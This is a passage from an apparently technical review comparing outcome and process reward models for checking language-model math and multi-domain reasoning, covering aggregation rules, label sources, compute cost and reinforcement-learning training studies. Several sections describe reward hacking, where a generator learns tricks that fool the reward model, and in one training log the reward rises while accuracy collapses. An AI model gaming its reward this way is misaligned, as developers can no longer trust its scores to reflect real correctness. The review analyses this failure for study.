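|---|---|---|
| Training solutions | OpenAI's human-labelled set, from GPT-4 | 84,098, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Source of step labels | people | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
| ORM's label | whether people had marked every step correct | whether the final answer was right |
| Backbones | 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | 8 and 14 billion parameters |
| Test solutions | from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | from five generators |

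In mathematics, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM when choosing among 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. With the smaller backbone, the discriminative ORM did worse than majority voting. The generative models beat both discriminative models, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM. Lee and colleagues plot these results but don't give the exact values.

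The paper presents its mathematics results as agreeing with earlier findings, and they do agree in direction. But the experiment differs from a comparison of step labels with answer-key labels in two ways. First, the ORM's labels were derived from human step labels, so its training data had none of the false positives an answer key would let through, which should have helped it. Second, both models trained on OpenAI's human-labelled solutions. Too few of these are correct to make a good training set for an ORM, which may be why the ORM lost to majority voting. The generative models trained on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" verdicts, and with that balance the ORM came out ahead.

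Across the 14 domains the advantage disappeared. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy on 2,063 questions with the 14-billion-parameter backbone.

| Generator at test time | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
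| gemma-2-9b-it | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

The discriminative ORM and PRM are within a point of each other in every row, and neither is always ahead. The generative ORM beats the discriminative one by 2 to 5 points. The same overall pattern held with two other backbones, one from a different model family, so the tie is unlikely to be due to a quirk of one backbone.

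All the reward models trained only on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the training and test generators differ in four of the five rows. This mismatch did surprisingly little harm. The ORM gained 12.8 points over majority voting on solutions from SmolLM3-3B, compared with 7.4 points on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It gained almost nothing on the 70-billion-parameter model's solutions, but the experiment can't show whether that is because those solutions were unfamiliar or because their mistakes were harder to spot.

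Lee and colleagues trained every model with LoRA, a low-compute method that adds small trainable matrices and leaves the backbone's weights unchanged. They expect full training to give the same overall pattern but didn't test this. Halving the PRM's learning rate lowered its best-of-16 accuracy by 1.5 points, and doubling its LoRA rank, which controls the size of the added matrices, raised it by 0.5. These changes in accuracy are as large as the gaps between the ORM and the PRM, so the two can only be called about equal.

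The generative ORM won, but it took over 100 times as long to judge a solution as a discriminative model took to produce a single score, because it wrote ten checks per solution and averaged their verdicts. In the same computing time, a developer using the discriminative ORM could sample many more solutions, although more samples don't always help. The generative PRM scored lower than the generative ORM, but it also had the much smaller training set described earlier, so the gap between them has more than one possible cause.

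The two results don't show that step labels help only in mathematics, since more than the subject changed between them. The multi-domain labels also depend on the labelling standard. *ContextPRM* (2025) relabelled the same 84,098 solutions with GPT-4o mini under a stricter standard, which puts more weight on whether each step follows logically from the one before, even if the step is correct in isolation. The first error moved to an earlier step in 43% of the solutions, including a quarter of those that the original labels had treated as flawless. Much of this change reflects the new standard rather than mistakes in the old labels, but PRMs trained on the two sets would learn quite different things.

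Lee and colleagues similarly replaced about 60% of the step labels with new ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash. On solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the discriminative PRM's score rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the ORM. The PRM's 1.2-point lead could still be due to chance, though it suggests that label quality accounts for part of the tie. Lee and colleagues also attribute the tie to the greater length of the multi-domain solutions.

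To separate the effect of subject from that of label source, one could have Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label the steps of the mathematics solutions, then retrain the PRM with the same backbone and settings. If the PRM no longer beat the ORM, the labels would be the likelier cause of the multi-domain tie. If it still did, the likelier causes would be the subject matter, the length of the solutions or the multiple-choice format.

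## How step scores become a ranking

An ORM gives each solution a single score, but a PRM scores each of a solution's T steps, giving p₁ to p_T. The developer has to choose an aggregation rule to combine these step scores. A team that tries several rules and reports the best gives the PRM a little extra tuning that the ORM doesn't get.

### Four rules and a case where they disagree

Four rules are in common use:

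- **Product:** p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the step scores
- **Mean:** (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T
- **Last step:** p_T alone

Suppose a generator writes two solutions to the same problem. One has 25 sound steps, and the PRM scores each of them 0.97. The other has five steps, and the PRM gives 0.60 to a flawed third step and 0.97 to the rest.

| Rule | 25 sound steps | Five steps, one flawed | Solution chosen |
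|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.47 | 0.53 | flawed |
| Minimum | 0.97 | 0.60 | sound |
| Mean | 0.97 | 0.90 | sound |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.97 | tie |

The product picks the flawed solution because 25 small deductions lower the score more than one large one. Whether this is a fault of the rule depends on what 0.97 means. If 3% of the steps with that score are wrong, a solution with 25 of them has a 47% chance of being flawless, and the product is the right estimate. If the PRM never goes above 0.97 even for obviously correct steps, the product just penalises length. Small changes in the scores can change the ranking. At 0.97 per step, a sound solution loses to the flawed one once it has 21 steps, but at 0.99 it would need 55.

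The other rules also have weaknesses. The minimum ranks a solution with ten steps at 0.80 above one with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.75, although the products of their step scores are 0.11 and 0.69. The mean gives too little weight to a fatal error, so a ten-step solution with one step at 0 and the rest at 1 still gets 0.90.

How best to combine step scores also depends on where the labels came from. A PRM trained on rollout labels estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from each step. If it gives all five steps of a solution 0.80, it predicts an 80% chance of success at every step, but multiplying the scores gives 0.33 because that counts the same doubt five times. Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, therefore recommend the last-step rule for rollout labels, and the product or minimum for labels from people or a judge model.

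### How much the rule changes published results

OpenAI's labellers could mark a step as neutral, for instance if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion. Lightman and colleagues therefore had to decide how to count neutral steps as well as how to combine the scores. They report the large PRM's accuracy for all four combinations, choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem:

| | Product | Minimum |
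|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as correct | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as incorrect | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The four scores span 0.8 points, or four of the 500 test problems. The headline figure is the highest, but even the lowest leaves the PRM 5.0 points ahead of the ORM, so the choice of rule can't explain OpenAI's result. The rules probably give such similar results because the best of 1,860 solutions tends to have scores close to 1 at every step, which gives it both a high product and a high minimum. Lightman and colleagues note that the product creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps.

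The rule matters more when the two arms are close. Lee and colleagues scored their multi-domain PRM in four ways, with 16 solutions per question:

| Generator at test time | ORM | PRM, minimum | PRM, product | PRM, mean | PRM, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 61.1% | 60.3% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.7% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.9% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 64.2% |
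| gemma-2-9b-it | 61.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.2% | 72.6% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 71.9% |

Lee and colleagues call the differences between rules marginal, which is fair for the minimum and the product, but the PRM performs up to 2.5 points worse with the mean than with the minimum. Had they used the mean, they would have found an ORM lead of 1.4 to 3.3 points for four of the five generators instead of a tie.

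Changing the rule can also reverse the ranking of two PRMs. Zhang and colleagues trained two on the same backbone, one with Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and the other with OpenAI's human labels. They used each PRM to choose among eight solutions and averaged the results over seven tests. The rollout-trained PRM led 65.4% to 64.7% under the last-step rule, but the human-trained PRM led 64.9% to 64.3% under the product and 65.6% to 64.9% under the minimum.

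That reversal fits the team's advice better than its other results do. Four of the PRMs it tested were trained on Math-Shepherd-style rollout labels. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, the last-step rule was best for only one of them. With a 72-billion-parameter generator, the product was best for all four, in one case beating the last-step rule by 2.8 points. Reporting results under several rules is therefore more informative than relying on a theoretical argument for one.

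The same issue arises when language models judge solutions without special training. Zhang and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview choose among eight solutions in two ways. Accuracy averaged 65.3% when they ranked solutions by the share of steps the model marked correct, and 67.6% when the model compared solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament.

### Longer solutions

The 25-step example suggests that PRMs may be at a disadvantage on long solutions, and Lee and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this. They define a reward model's error as the logarithm of its estimate that a solution is right, minus the logarithm of the true probability. Under the product rule, the logarithm of a PRM's estimate is a sum over the steps, so the errors on individual steps add up. For a solution of T steps, they prove that

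expected squared error of the PRM ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T.

Here σ² is a lower limit on the average variance of the error per step. The term 2kρ accounts for partial cancellation between errors on nearby steps. Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and ρ limits how much errors within k steps of each other can cancel. The theorem assumes that σ² is larger than 2kρ, so the bound grows in proportion to length. For example, if the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.05 per step, their sum would have a standard deviation of 0.11 after five steps and 0.25 after 25.

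The matching theorem for ORMs gives an upper limit on the error that doesn't grow with solution length. But it assumes that the ORM's random error has such a limit, which is most of what the theorem is meant to prove, and it treats the ORM's systematic error as constant. An ORM, too, may have more chances to overlook a mistake in a longer solution. The theorems explain how a PRM's errors can accumulate, but they don't establish that an ORM avoids the problem.

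The proofs also differ from the experiments because they multiply the step scores, while the team's discriminative PRM used the minimum, which doesn't accumulate errors in the same way. Even a large error in the score needn't change a ranking. If all 16 solutions to a problem have about ten steps and the PRM underrates them equally, the best one still comes first.

To test the prediction, Lee and colleagues sorted multi-domain solutions into eight groups by length, from 1–2 steps up to 14–162. As length increased, the PRMs became considerably worse than the ORMs at judging whether the final answer was right. They accepted a solution if its score was above 0.5. The lowest of 50 step scores will usually be lower than the lowest of five, so a fixed cut-off rejects long solutions more often, even if the PRM ranks them well.

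Best-of-N needs no cut-off, and there the evidence is weaker. Lee and colleagues calculated how each model's gain over majority voting in a domain correlated with the average number of steps in that domain:

| Reward model | Correlation between gain and length |
|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 0.32 |
| Discriminative PRM | −0.06 |
| Generative ORM | 0.40 |
| Generative PRM | −0.61 |

With 14 domains, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Only the generative PRM's correlation does, and filtering had removed many long solutions from that model's training data. For the usual kind of PRM, these results show no clear penalty for length in best-of-N.

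### Solutions that recover from an error

A PRM may also undervalue a solution that corrects itself. In the apple problem, a model might write 12 × 4 = 46, correct this to 48 and finish with the right profit of $18. If the solution's score is the minimum or product of its step scores, the low score for the faulty line would still reduce it. PRMs trained only on steps up to the first mistake also have no examples of successful corrections in their training data.

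Lee and colleagues looked for this effect in ProcessBench, where people marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution. In 15.3% of its 3,400 solutions, the final answer is right despite a wrong step. The ORMs accepted these solutions more often than the PRMs did, and the gap was wider with a 7-billion-parameter backbone than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

The ORMs weren't just recognising familiar answers. When the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' scores dropped significantly.

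Even so, accepting these solutions is an advantage only if they should be accepted. Lee and colleagues counted them all as correct, so a model that accepted everything would have received full marks. The mathematics ORMs were trained on labels that marked a solution correct only if every step was correct, so by that standard they should have rejected these solutions too.

Zhang and colleagues used what appear to be the same 521 solutions for the opposite purpose, treating them as false positives and giving a PRM credit for locating the error. A PRM that rejects such a solution for the right reason therefore passes their test but fails the other team's. Some of the solutions may correct an earlier mistake, while others may contain two mistakes that cancel out, such as 12 × 4 = 46 followed by 46 − 30 = 18. Neither team reports how many solutions are of each kind, so the results can't show which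 reward models judge them better.

### Why best-of-N can miss good step checking

Best-of-N accuracy has a similar problem, because it counts a chosen solution as correct whenever its final answer is right. Suppose only one of eight solutions reaches the right answer, and it does so through a wrong step. A perfect step checker would find a flaw in all eight and might choose any of them. A reward model that missed the wrong step but scored plausible answers highly could choose the solution with the right answer and get higher accuracy.

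Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem while developing their own PRMs. They first trained two on rollout labels, one with hard labels and one with soft, using solutions to about 500,000 problems. They trained a third on OpenAI's human labels. Each PRM chose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to each problem in seven tests. None beat majority voting, which averaged 66.2%, while the PRMs averaged between 64.4% and 65.5%. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 74.7% of problems, so better choices could have raised the scores.

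The team then ran the comparison of rollout and judge labels described in an earlier section, and included human labels as well:

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two measures rank the label sources in opposite orders. Judged by best-of-8 alone, human labels would seem the worst of the three, although they were far better for finding errors. But the differences in best-of-8 are small and partly depend on the aggregation rule. Using the minimum instead of the product, which the table uses, raises the human-trained PRM's accuracy to 65.6% and removes most of its deficit, though another rule might also raise the rollout-trained PRM's score.

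Best-of-8 scores can reveal little about how well a PRM checks steps. Two PRMs with the same backbone, one trained on human labels and the other on Math-Shepherd's labels, differed by only 0.6 points in best-of-8 under the product rule. On the 521 ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps, the PRM trained on human labels located the error in an average of 38.2% across the benchmark's four parts, compared with 3.8% for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

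Zhang and colleagues argue that tuning PRMs for best-of-N makes them behave like ORMs. As evidence, they report that four public PRMs gave more than 40% of solutions their lowest step score at the final step, which usually contains the answer. In a ten-step solution, the lowest score would fall there 10% of the time by chance. When a solution's lowest score is at the final step, the minimum rule scores the whole solution by that step alone.

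Tuning for best-of-N is one possible cause of the focus on the final step, and the training labels are another. Two of the four models, both called EurusPRM, used the implicit method of Yuan and colleagues, which learns step scores from final-answer labels. Math-Shepherd's PRM learned from rollout labels, which can place an error later than it occurs. These models might have focused on the final step even if their developers had tuned them for a different measure.

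The Qwen team's largest models show the same split between choosing answers and finding errors. Its 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 69.3% in best-of-8, and its ORM of the same size averaged 68.9%. On ProcessBench, where the team had the ORM score each solution one step at a time, the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. The two models differ in training data as well as in type of label, and an ORM doesn't normally score partial solutions. Still, two reward models can nearly tie in best-of-N without being equally good at checking reasoning.

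Scoring a method on ProcessBench also requires a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. Jia and colleagues tuned this threshold separately for three of their baselines, choosing the value that gave the best F1 on ProcessBench's MATH problems. Those problems also count towards the reported average, so the tuning gave these baselines some advantage. With the Qwen backbone, the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.2 to 0.5.

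Jia and colleagues made no such adjustment to the PRM they trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. A stricter threshold might well have helped it too, since the Qwen team's similar PRM accepted nearly every solution to the hardest problems. A threshold has no effect on best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### The number of samples and the way of voting

The number of candidate solutions can change the result even when everything else is equal. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained an ORM and a PRM on Math-Shepherd's data with the same backbone and software. The table shows the PRM's lead over the ORM on MATH-500, in points.

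| Reward-model backbone | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

With the Llama backbone, testing only eight samples would have shown a tie, and testing only 32 would have shown a clear win for step labels. By the earlier rule of thumb, a lead here must reach about 4.4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, and only three of the ten leads are that large. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one is correct, but also the chance that the reward model overrates a wrong one. The ORM with the Llama backbone fell from 47.4% with eight samples to 44.6% with 32.

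Comparing results at different values of N can be misleading if the tests also change. The Qwen team's large PRM led the ORM by 0.4 points in best-of-8 on seven tests but trailed by 1.3 points in best-of-64 on a partly different set of six. The ORM's lead there comes from AIME 2024, where it got 11 of 30 problems right and the PRM got seven. Without that test, the PRM would have led by 1.1 points.

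Some teams use the reward model to weight votes instead of picking a single solution. In weighted voting, each solution adds its score to the total for its final answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. Suppose three solutions give the answer 18 and have scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, while one gives 16 and has a score of 0.9. Best-of-N chooses 16, but weighted voting chooses 18, by 1.4 to 0.9.

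Weighted voting depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If a different aggregation rule squared every score in the example, the order would stay the same but 16 would win the vote, 0.81 to 0.66. Using weighted voting in only one arm of a comparison therefore adds a confound. Even when both arms use it, the PRM's aggregation rule has more influence than in best-of-N. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement from weighting votes with their PRM, so this choice probably mattered little in their study.

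### Different rules for different methods

Papers that propose a new kind of PRM often combine its step scores by one rule and those of older methods by another. The method in *Linking Process to Outcome* predicts, for each step t, the probability h(t) that the reasoning first goes wrong there. It scores a solution by the product of 1 − h(t) over all the steps. The ordinary PRM and two other baselines in the same experiment used the minimum step score, as their original papers did.

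The product is a natural choice for the new method because training optimises it directly, but the PRM might have done better with another rule. On MATH-500, the new method scored between 1.2 points lower and 3.0 points higher than the PRM. The Qwen team's results show that changing the rule can shift a PRM's average by a point or more, so the rule could account for part of the new method's advantage.

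Jia and colleagues also used different rules in their best-of-N tests. They used the product of the step scores for their own method and two others, and the minimum for the remaining three. Their comparison with the PRM trained on rollout labels is sound in this respect because both used the product, but their comparison with the implicit PRM changes the rule as well as the method.

Beam search adds another setting, the beam size. A reward model scores partial solutions, and the program continues only the best few. The beam size is the number it keeps. Zhang, Shan and colleagues tried three beam sizes for each method and put each method's best result in their main table. On Gaokao 2023, a set of Chinese exam problems, the table lists 35.6% for the ORM and 34.7% for the PRM when the search generates four candidates at a time, but these figures come from different beam sizes. With a beam size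 of one for both, the PRM was ahead by 34.7% to 33.0%. Picking the best result treats both methods alike, but it can favour the method whose results vary more across settings.

### The cost of checking a solution

An ordinary ORM and PRM of the same size take about the same time to score a solution, since each reads it once. Generative reward models are much slower. Lee and colleagues measured the average time per solution on their multi-domain test, with ten checks for each generative model:

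| Reward model | Seconds per solution | Seconds for 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM or PRM | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| Generative PRM | 0.0306 | 0.49 |
| Generative ORM | 0.0571 | 0.91 |

Comparing a generative ORM with a discriminative PRM thus changes both the compute and the kind of label. In mathematics, the generative models generally improved as they wrote more checks, but with only a few checks, the generative PRM could perform worse than the discriminative models.

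The generative ORM and PRM wrote the same number of checks but used different amounts of compute. The PRM stops at the first mistake it finds, so it took only about half as long. In the time the ORM took to write ten checks, the PRM could have written about 19. Some of the ORM's lead may therefore come from extra compute, although doubling the PRM's checks might not close the gap, which reached almost six points with some generators.

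## Reranking results and training results

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI kept their generator fixed and used the reward models only to choose among its solutions. The reward model that reranks better won't necessarily train a better generator.

### Why a good reranker can train a poor generator

Each reinforcement learning update makes high-scoring solutions more likely, so the generator's solutions become less like those the reward model was trained on. The generator also becomes more likely to make any mistakes that the reward model scores too highly, which is known as reward hacking.

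A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Training methods often maximise the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Under the version of this objective in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, the ideal trained generator writes solution y with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is its original probability and r(y) its reward. Suppose half of a generator's solutions are correct and score 0.9, while one in a thousand contains a trick that fools the reward model into a score of 1.0. The rest are wrong and score 0.2. Best-of-16 meets the trick on only 1.6% of problems. After training with β = 0.02, the ideal generator would use it in 23% of solutions, and with β = 0.01 in 98%. A reranking test would barely register a flaw that ruins the training run.

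Training, unlike reranking, also requires deciding how much credit each step gets. The rollout labels for the apple problem can illustrate this if we assume that 75% of continuations succeed before the model has written anything.

| Step | Success rate after the step | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 120 apples | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| 2. 108 good apples | 0.875 | 0 |
| 3. 12 bags | 1 | +0.125 |
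| 4. 12 × 4 = 46 dollars | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 5. 16 dollars | 0 | −0.125 |

If the reward for each step is its success rate, this wrong solution earns 2.875 in total. Restating the second step would add another 0.875, bringing the total above the maximum of 3 for a flawless three-step solution. Rewarding the change in success rate removes that incentive, because the changes always add up to the final rate minus the starting rate, however many steps there are. In reinforcement learning, the success rate is a Q-function and the change is an advantage. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, while Q-functions can lead to a worse one.

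The training records in *Logs of PURE* show how a bad choice of training settings can make a model worse. PURE is a method for training generators with a PRM, here starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When its developers credited each solution with the sum of its step rewards, all the metrics changed abruptly by training step 30. By training step 80, the average benchmark score had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. By training step 300, the reward from the PRM had risen, but the model answered almost none of the training problems correctly. Training stayed stable when the developers credited the minimum step reward instead. It was also stable with the sum when they supplied 8,000 reference answers instead of 800, so the collapse depended on how much final-answer checking accompanied the PRM. Another setting led the model to write answers consisting of one extremely long step.

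The developers also compared three sources of reward. Answer checks alone reached 48.3%, the PRM alone 49.3%, and the two together 53.3%. These scores are averages over five tests. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the average by two-thirds of a point. The PRM's one-point lead over answer checks is therefore very weak evidence that it is the better reward. The combined score is more impressive, but it is the best of four data mixtures, and the other three scored between 48.3% and 50.9%.

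### DeepMind's two search procedures

Uesato and colleagues trained generators against both an ORM and a PRM using expert iteration. In each round, a search guided by the reward model finds good solutions to the training problems, and the generator is trained to imitate them. The team ran five rounds and kept the best. Starting from the generator fine-tuned on worked solutions, they got final-answer error of 12.7% with the ORM and 12.9% with the PRM, and trace error of 3.4% and 3.8%, respectively.

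Those figures include reranking, since each trained generator produced 96 solutions per test problem and its own reward model helped choose among them. The team also reports final-answer error without the reward model. In the table, "greedy" means one solution per problem, generated by always taking the most probable next token.

| Training after fine-tuning | Greedy | Majority voting | With a reward model |
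|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% |
| Final-answer check | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% |
| ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |
| PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% |

The greedy column comes closest to measuring what the generator learned, and the ORM leads there by 3.2 points. The earlier rule of thumb requires about 2.6 points at this error rate, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead disappears with majority voting, so a reader could cite the same experiment as a tie or as a win for the ORM, depending on how the generator will be used.

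The greedy gap doesn't isolate the effect of label type either, because the two searches differed. For the ORM, the generator wrote 96 complete solutions and the search kept the one with the highest score. For the PRM, the generator wrote 96 candidates for the first step, the search kept the best, and they repeated this for up to 15 steps. The amount of text generated was similar, since both searches produce 576 steps when solutions are six steps long. But the step-by-step search can't undo a bad early choice. In early experiments, the team had found that choosing after every step instead of after the whole solution raised final-answer error at test time by one to two points, so the PRM arm probably imitated slightly worse solutions. Training another generator on whole solutions chosen by the PRM would have separated the effect of the search from that of the labels.

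The PRM also built on the ORM's training, which makes similar results more likely. The difference in trace error is too small to interpret. Human raters checked 200 correctly answered problems per model, so a 0.4-point difference is less than one solution, and their disagreements put the ORM figure anywhere from 0% to 6.8%.

DeepMind trained two versions of the prompted generator without step labels, one on solutions that passed a final-answer check and the other on the solutions an ORM scored highest. After ORM reranking, trace error was 12.4% for the first and 5.5% for the second. The team attributes the difference to the ORM having learned to recognise correct steps. However, the selection also differed, since the first version learned from every solution with the right answer and the second only from the highest-scored one. The ranges for the two error rates also overlap. Still, "outcome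 reward" can mean either a direct check or a learned ORM, and the two may train quite different generators. Most recent comparisons use the direct check.

### A ten-point gap in a small model

The ten-point gap that Palandye and colleagues found on GSM8K is the largest advantage for step rewards among these training studies. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that samples several solutions to each problem and compares their rewards. Solution i receives the advantage

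Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely.

The process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in GSM8K's worked solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the worked one. Worked solutions in the GSM8K test set average 3.7 steps. If the training set is similar, the process reward could use nearly four reference numbers per problem, plus the expected length, while the outcome reward used one number. The last calculation usually produces the final answer, so the process reward covered most of what the outcome reward did. It could also penalise a valid solution that used a different method.

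Using the same training settings in both arms can still favor one reward over the other. With five samples per problem, a right-or-wrong reward gives GRPO no training signal when all five solutions are right or all five are wrong. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all five samples fail 77% of the time. With 16 samples, the chance that all fail drops to 44%. A process reward gives partial credit, so failed solutions usually still get different scores. That is a real benefit of step rewards, but a larger group would probably have narrowed the gap between the two arms.

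Palandye and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each arm only once, without repeating it under different random seeds, and they call the gap indicative. The ten-point gap is far larger than the choice of 1,319 test questions would explain, but the variation between training runs is unknown. One of their results suggests that it could be large. Mixing the two rewards gave 61.10% with 90% weight on process, 57.40% with 50% and 49.30% with 10%. The 10% mix scored 4.5 points below the pure outcome reward, although a little step information should help if it is the cause of the ten-point gain. They suspect that the two rewards conflict, but an unlucky run would produce the same pattern.

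Checkpoint choice is another weakness. The team measured test-set accuracy after each of the five passes through the training data but doesn't state which pass produced the reported scores. Picking the best of five for each arm would inflate both scores and favour the arm whose accuracy fluctuated more.

The claims about reasoning quality have a more basic problem. In the abstract, Palandye and colleagues write that process-only training gave higher step validity and stayed closer to the reference length. Their table of reasoning measures, based on 45 test questions, has the opposite result:

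| Reward | Test accuracy | Valid reasoning | Deviation from reference length | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.13% | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |

Process-only training is worst in all three columns on reasoning. The abstract's description fits the 90% mixture instead. The difference in valid reasoning is about 10 solutions against 18. These counts are too small to show firmly that process rewards damage reasoning, but the table doesn't support the claim that they improve it. The last column is the strangest, because training directly rewarded the share of matching steps, yet that share ended up lower than in both the model trained on final answers and the original model. Either the small sample is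 misleading or the reward and the evaluation measured different things. Until someone repeats the experiment, its accuracy result is better evidence that detailed reference solutions can help a small model than that step-level supervision helps.

### Training comparisons with closer controls

In *GRPO-VPS*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained each of two generators twice on the same 7,500 MATH problems, once with ordinary GRPO on final answers and once with a Skywork PRM in the same pipeline. Averaged over four tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator scored 40.7% with the PRM and 41.0% with final answers, while the 7-billion-parameter generator scored 52.0% with the PRM and 51.2% with final answers.

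The apparent tie depends on AIME 2024, which has as much weight in the average as the far larger MATH test. With the smaller generator, the PRM version trailed by 6.6 points, or two problems, on AIME and led by 2.6 points on MATH. Without AIME, it would lead by an average of 1.8 points with the smaller generator and 1.2 with the larger. These results are compatible with either a modest benefit from the PRM or none.

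The team's own method produces step rewards from the answer key. It splits each solution into segments and measures how probable the generator finds the correct answer after each one. If C_k is the probability after segment k, the segment's reward is

ΔC_k = C_k − C_(k−1).

In the apple problem, the probability of the answer 18 might fall from 0.8 to 0.2 after the incorrect step 12 × 4 = 46, so that step would score −0.6. This works like rewarding the change in success rate, but needs no rollouts. Adding this change in probability, ΔC_k, to the usual GRPO advantage gave averages of 43.6% and 52.3% for the two generators, the best result for each. On MATH, the combination scored 72.0%, compared with 68.8% for final answers alone and 50.1% for the step signal alone.

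By the definitions used here, this is still final-answer supervision, since nobody labelled a step. Its 2.6-point gain over GRPO with the smaller generator suggests that some of the benefit people attribute to step labels could come from distributing credit better, and it can't be evidence for the labels themselves. It is less certain how well ΔC_k identifies good steps. Wang and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's human labels and reported precision of 74–77%. If that refers to correct steps, it is hardly better than calling every step correct, because about 73% of the labelled steps in that dataset are correct.

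In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) held the PRM fixed and changed only how its scores entered the reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with final-answer checks plus scores from a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The PRM gave wrong solutions an average score of about 0.56, so adding its raw scores to the reward encouraged fluent mistakes. Their remedy, "centring", subtracts the average score of a problem's wrong solutions from the score of each one. For one optimisation problem, a wrong solution scored 0.736 and the wrong solutions averaged 0.643, so centring reduced its bonus to 0.093.

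| How the PRM's scores entered the reward | Samples per problem | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 8 | 68.4% |
| Not used | 16 | 69.7% |
| Added without centring | 8 | 67.8% |
| Added with centring | 8 | 74.9% |
| Added with centring | 4 | 74.1% |
| Added separately at each step | 4 | 65.7% |
| Converted into pairwise rankings | 4 | 60.9% |

With eight samples, the same PRM either adds 6.5 points or takes away 0.6, depending on how it is used. With four samples, the choice of method makes a difference of 13 points. Researchers who tried only one of these methods could have concluded either that step-level rewards help or that they don't, depending on which method they chose.

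Step information may not be the only source of the 6.5-point gain. A PRM with several times as many parameters as the generator may pass some of its ability on to the generator. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also acknowledge that their efficiency figures leave out much of the compute needed to run the PRM. Centring widens the gap between right and wrong answers, because correct solutions keep their full PRM score while wrong ones average zero, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger final-answer signal. The paper averages ten runs, but calls them independent in one place and evaluation runs in another, so the reported spread may not cover differences between training runs.

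Other teams give reward only when the final answer is correct. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this rule on synthetic logic problems, so a solution with a wrong answer earned nothing even if its reasoning was partly right. The rule keeps fluent but wrong solutions from earning any reward, but it also removes the partial credit that helped Palandye's small model on hard problems.

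### Equal accuracy, different reasoning

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, give the clearest example of models that tie on accuracy but differ in their reasoning. They first taught Qwen3-0.6B to write GSM8K solutions in a fixed format so that a program could extract each calculation. They then trained it with GRPO, either rewarding final answers alone or adding rewards for correct arithmetic and for a final answer that matches the reasoning.

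| Training | Accuracy | Correct arithmetic | Answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 44.6% | 0.638 | 0.821 |
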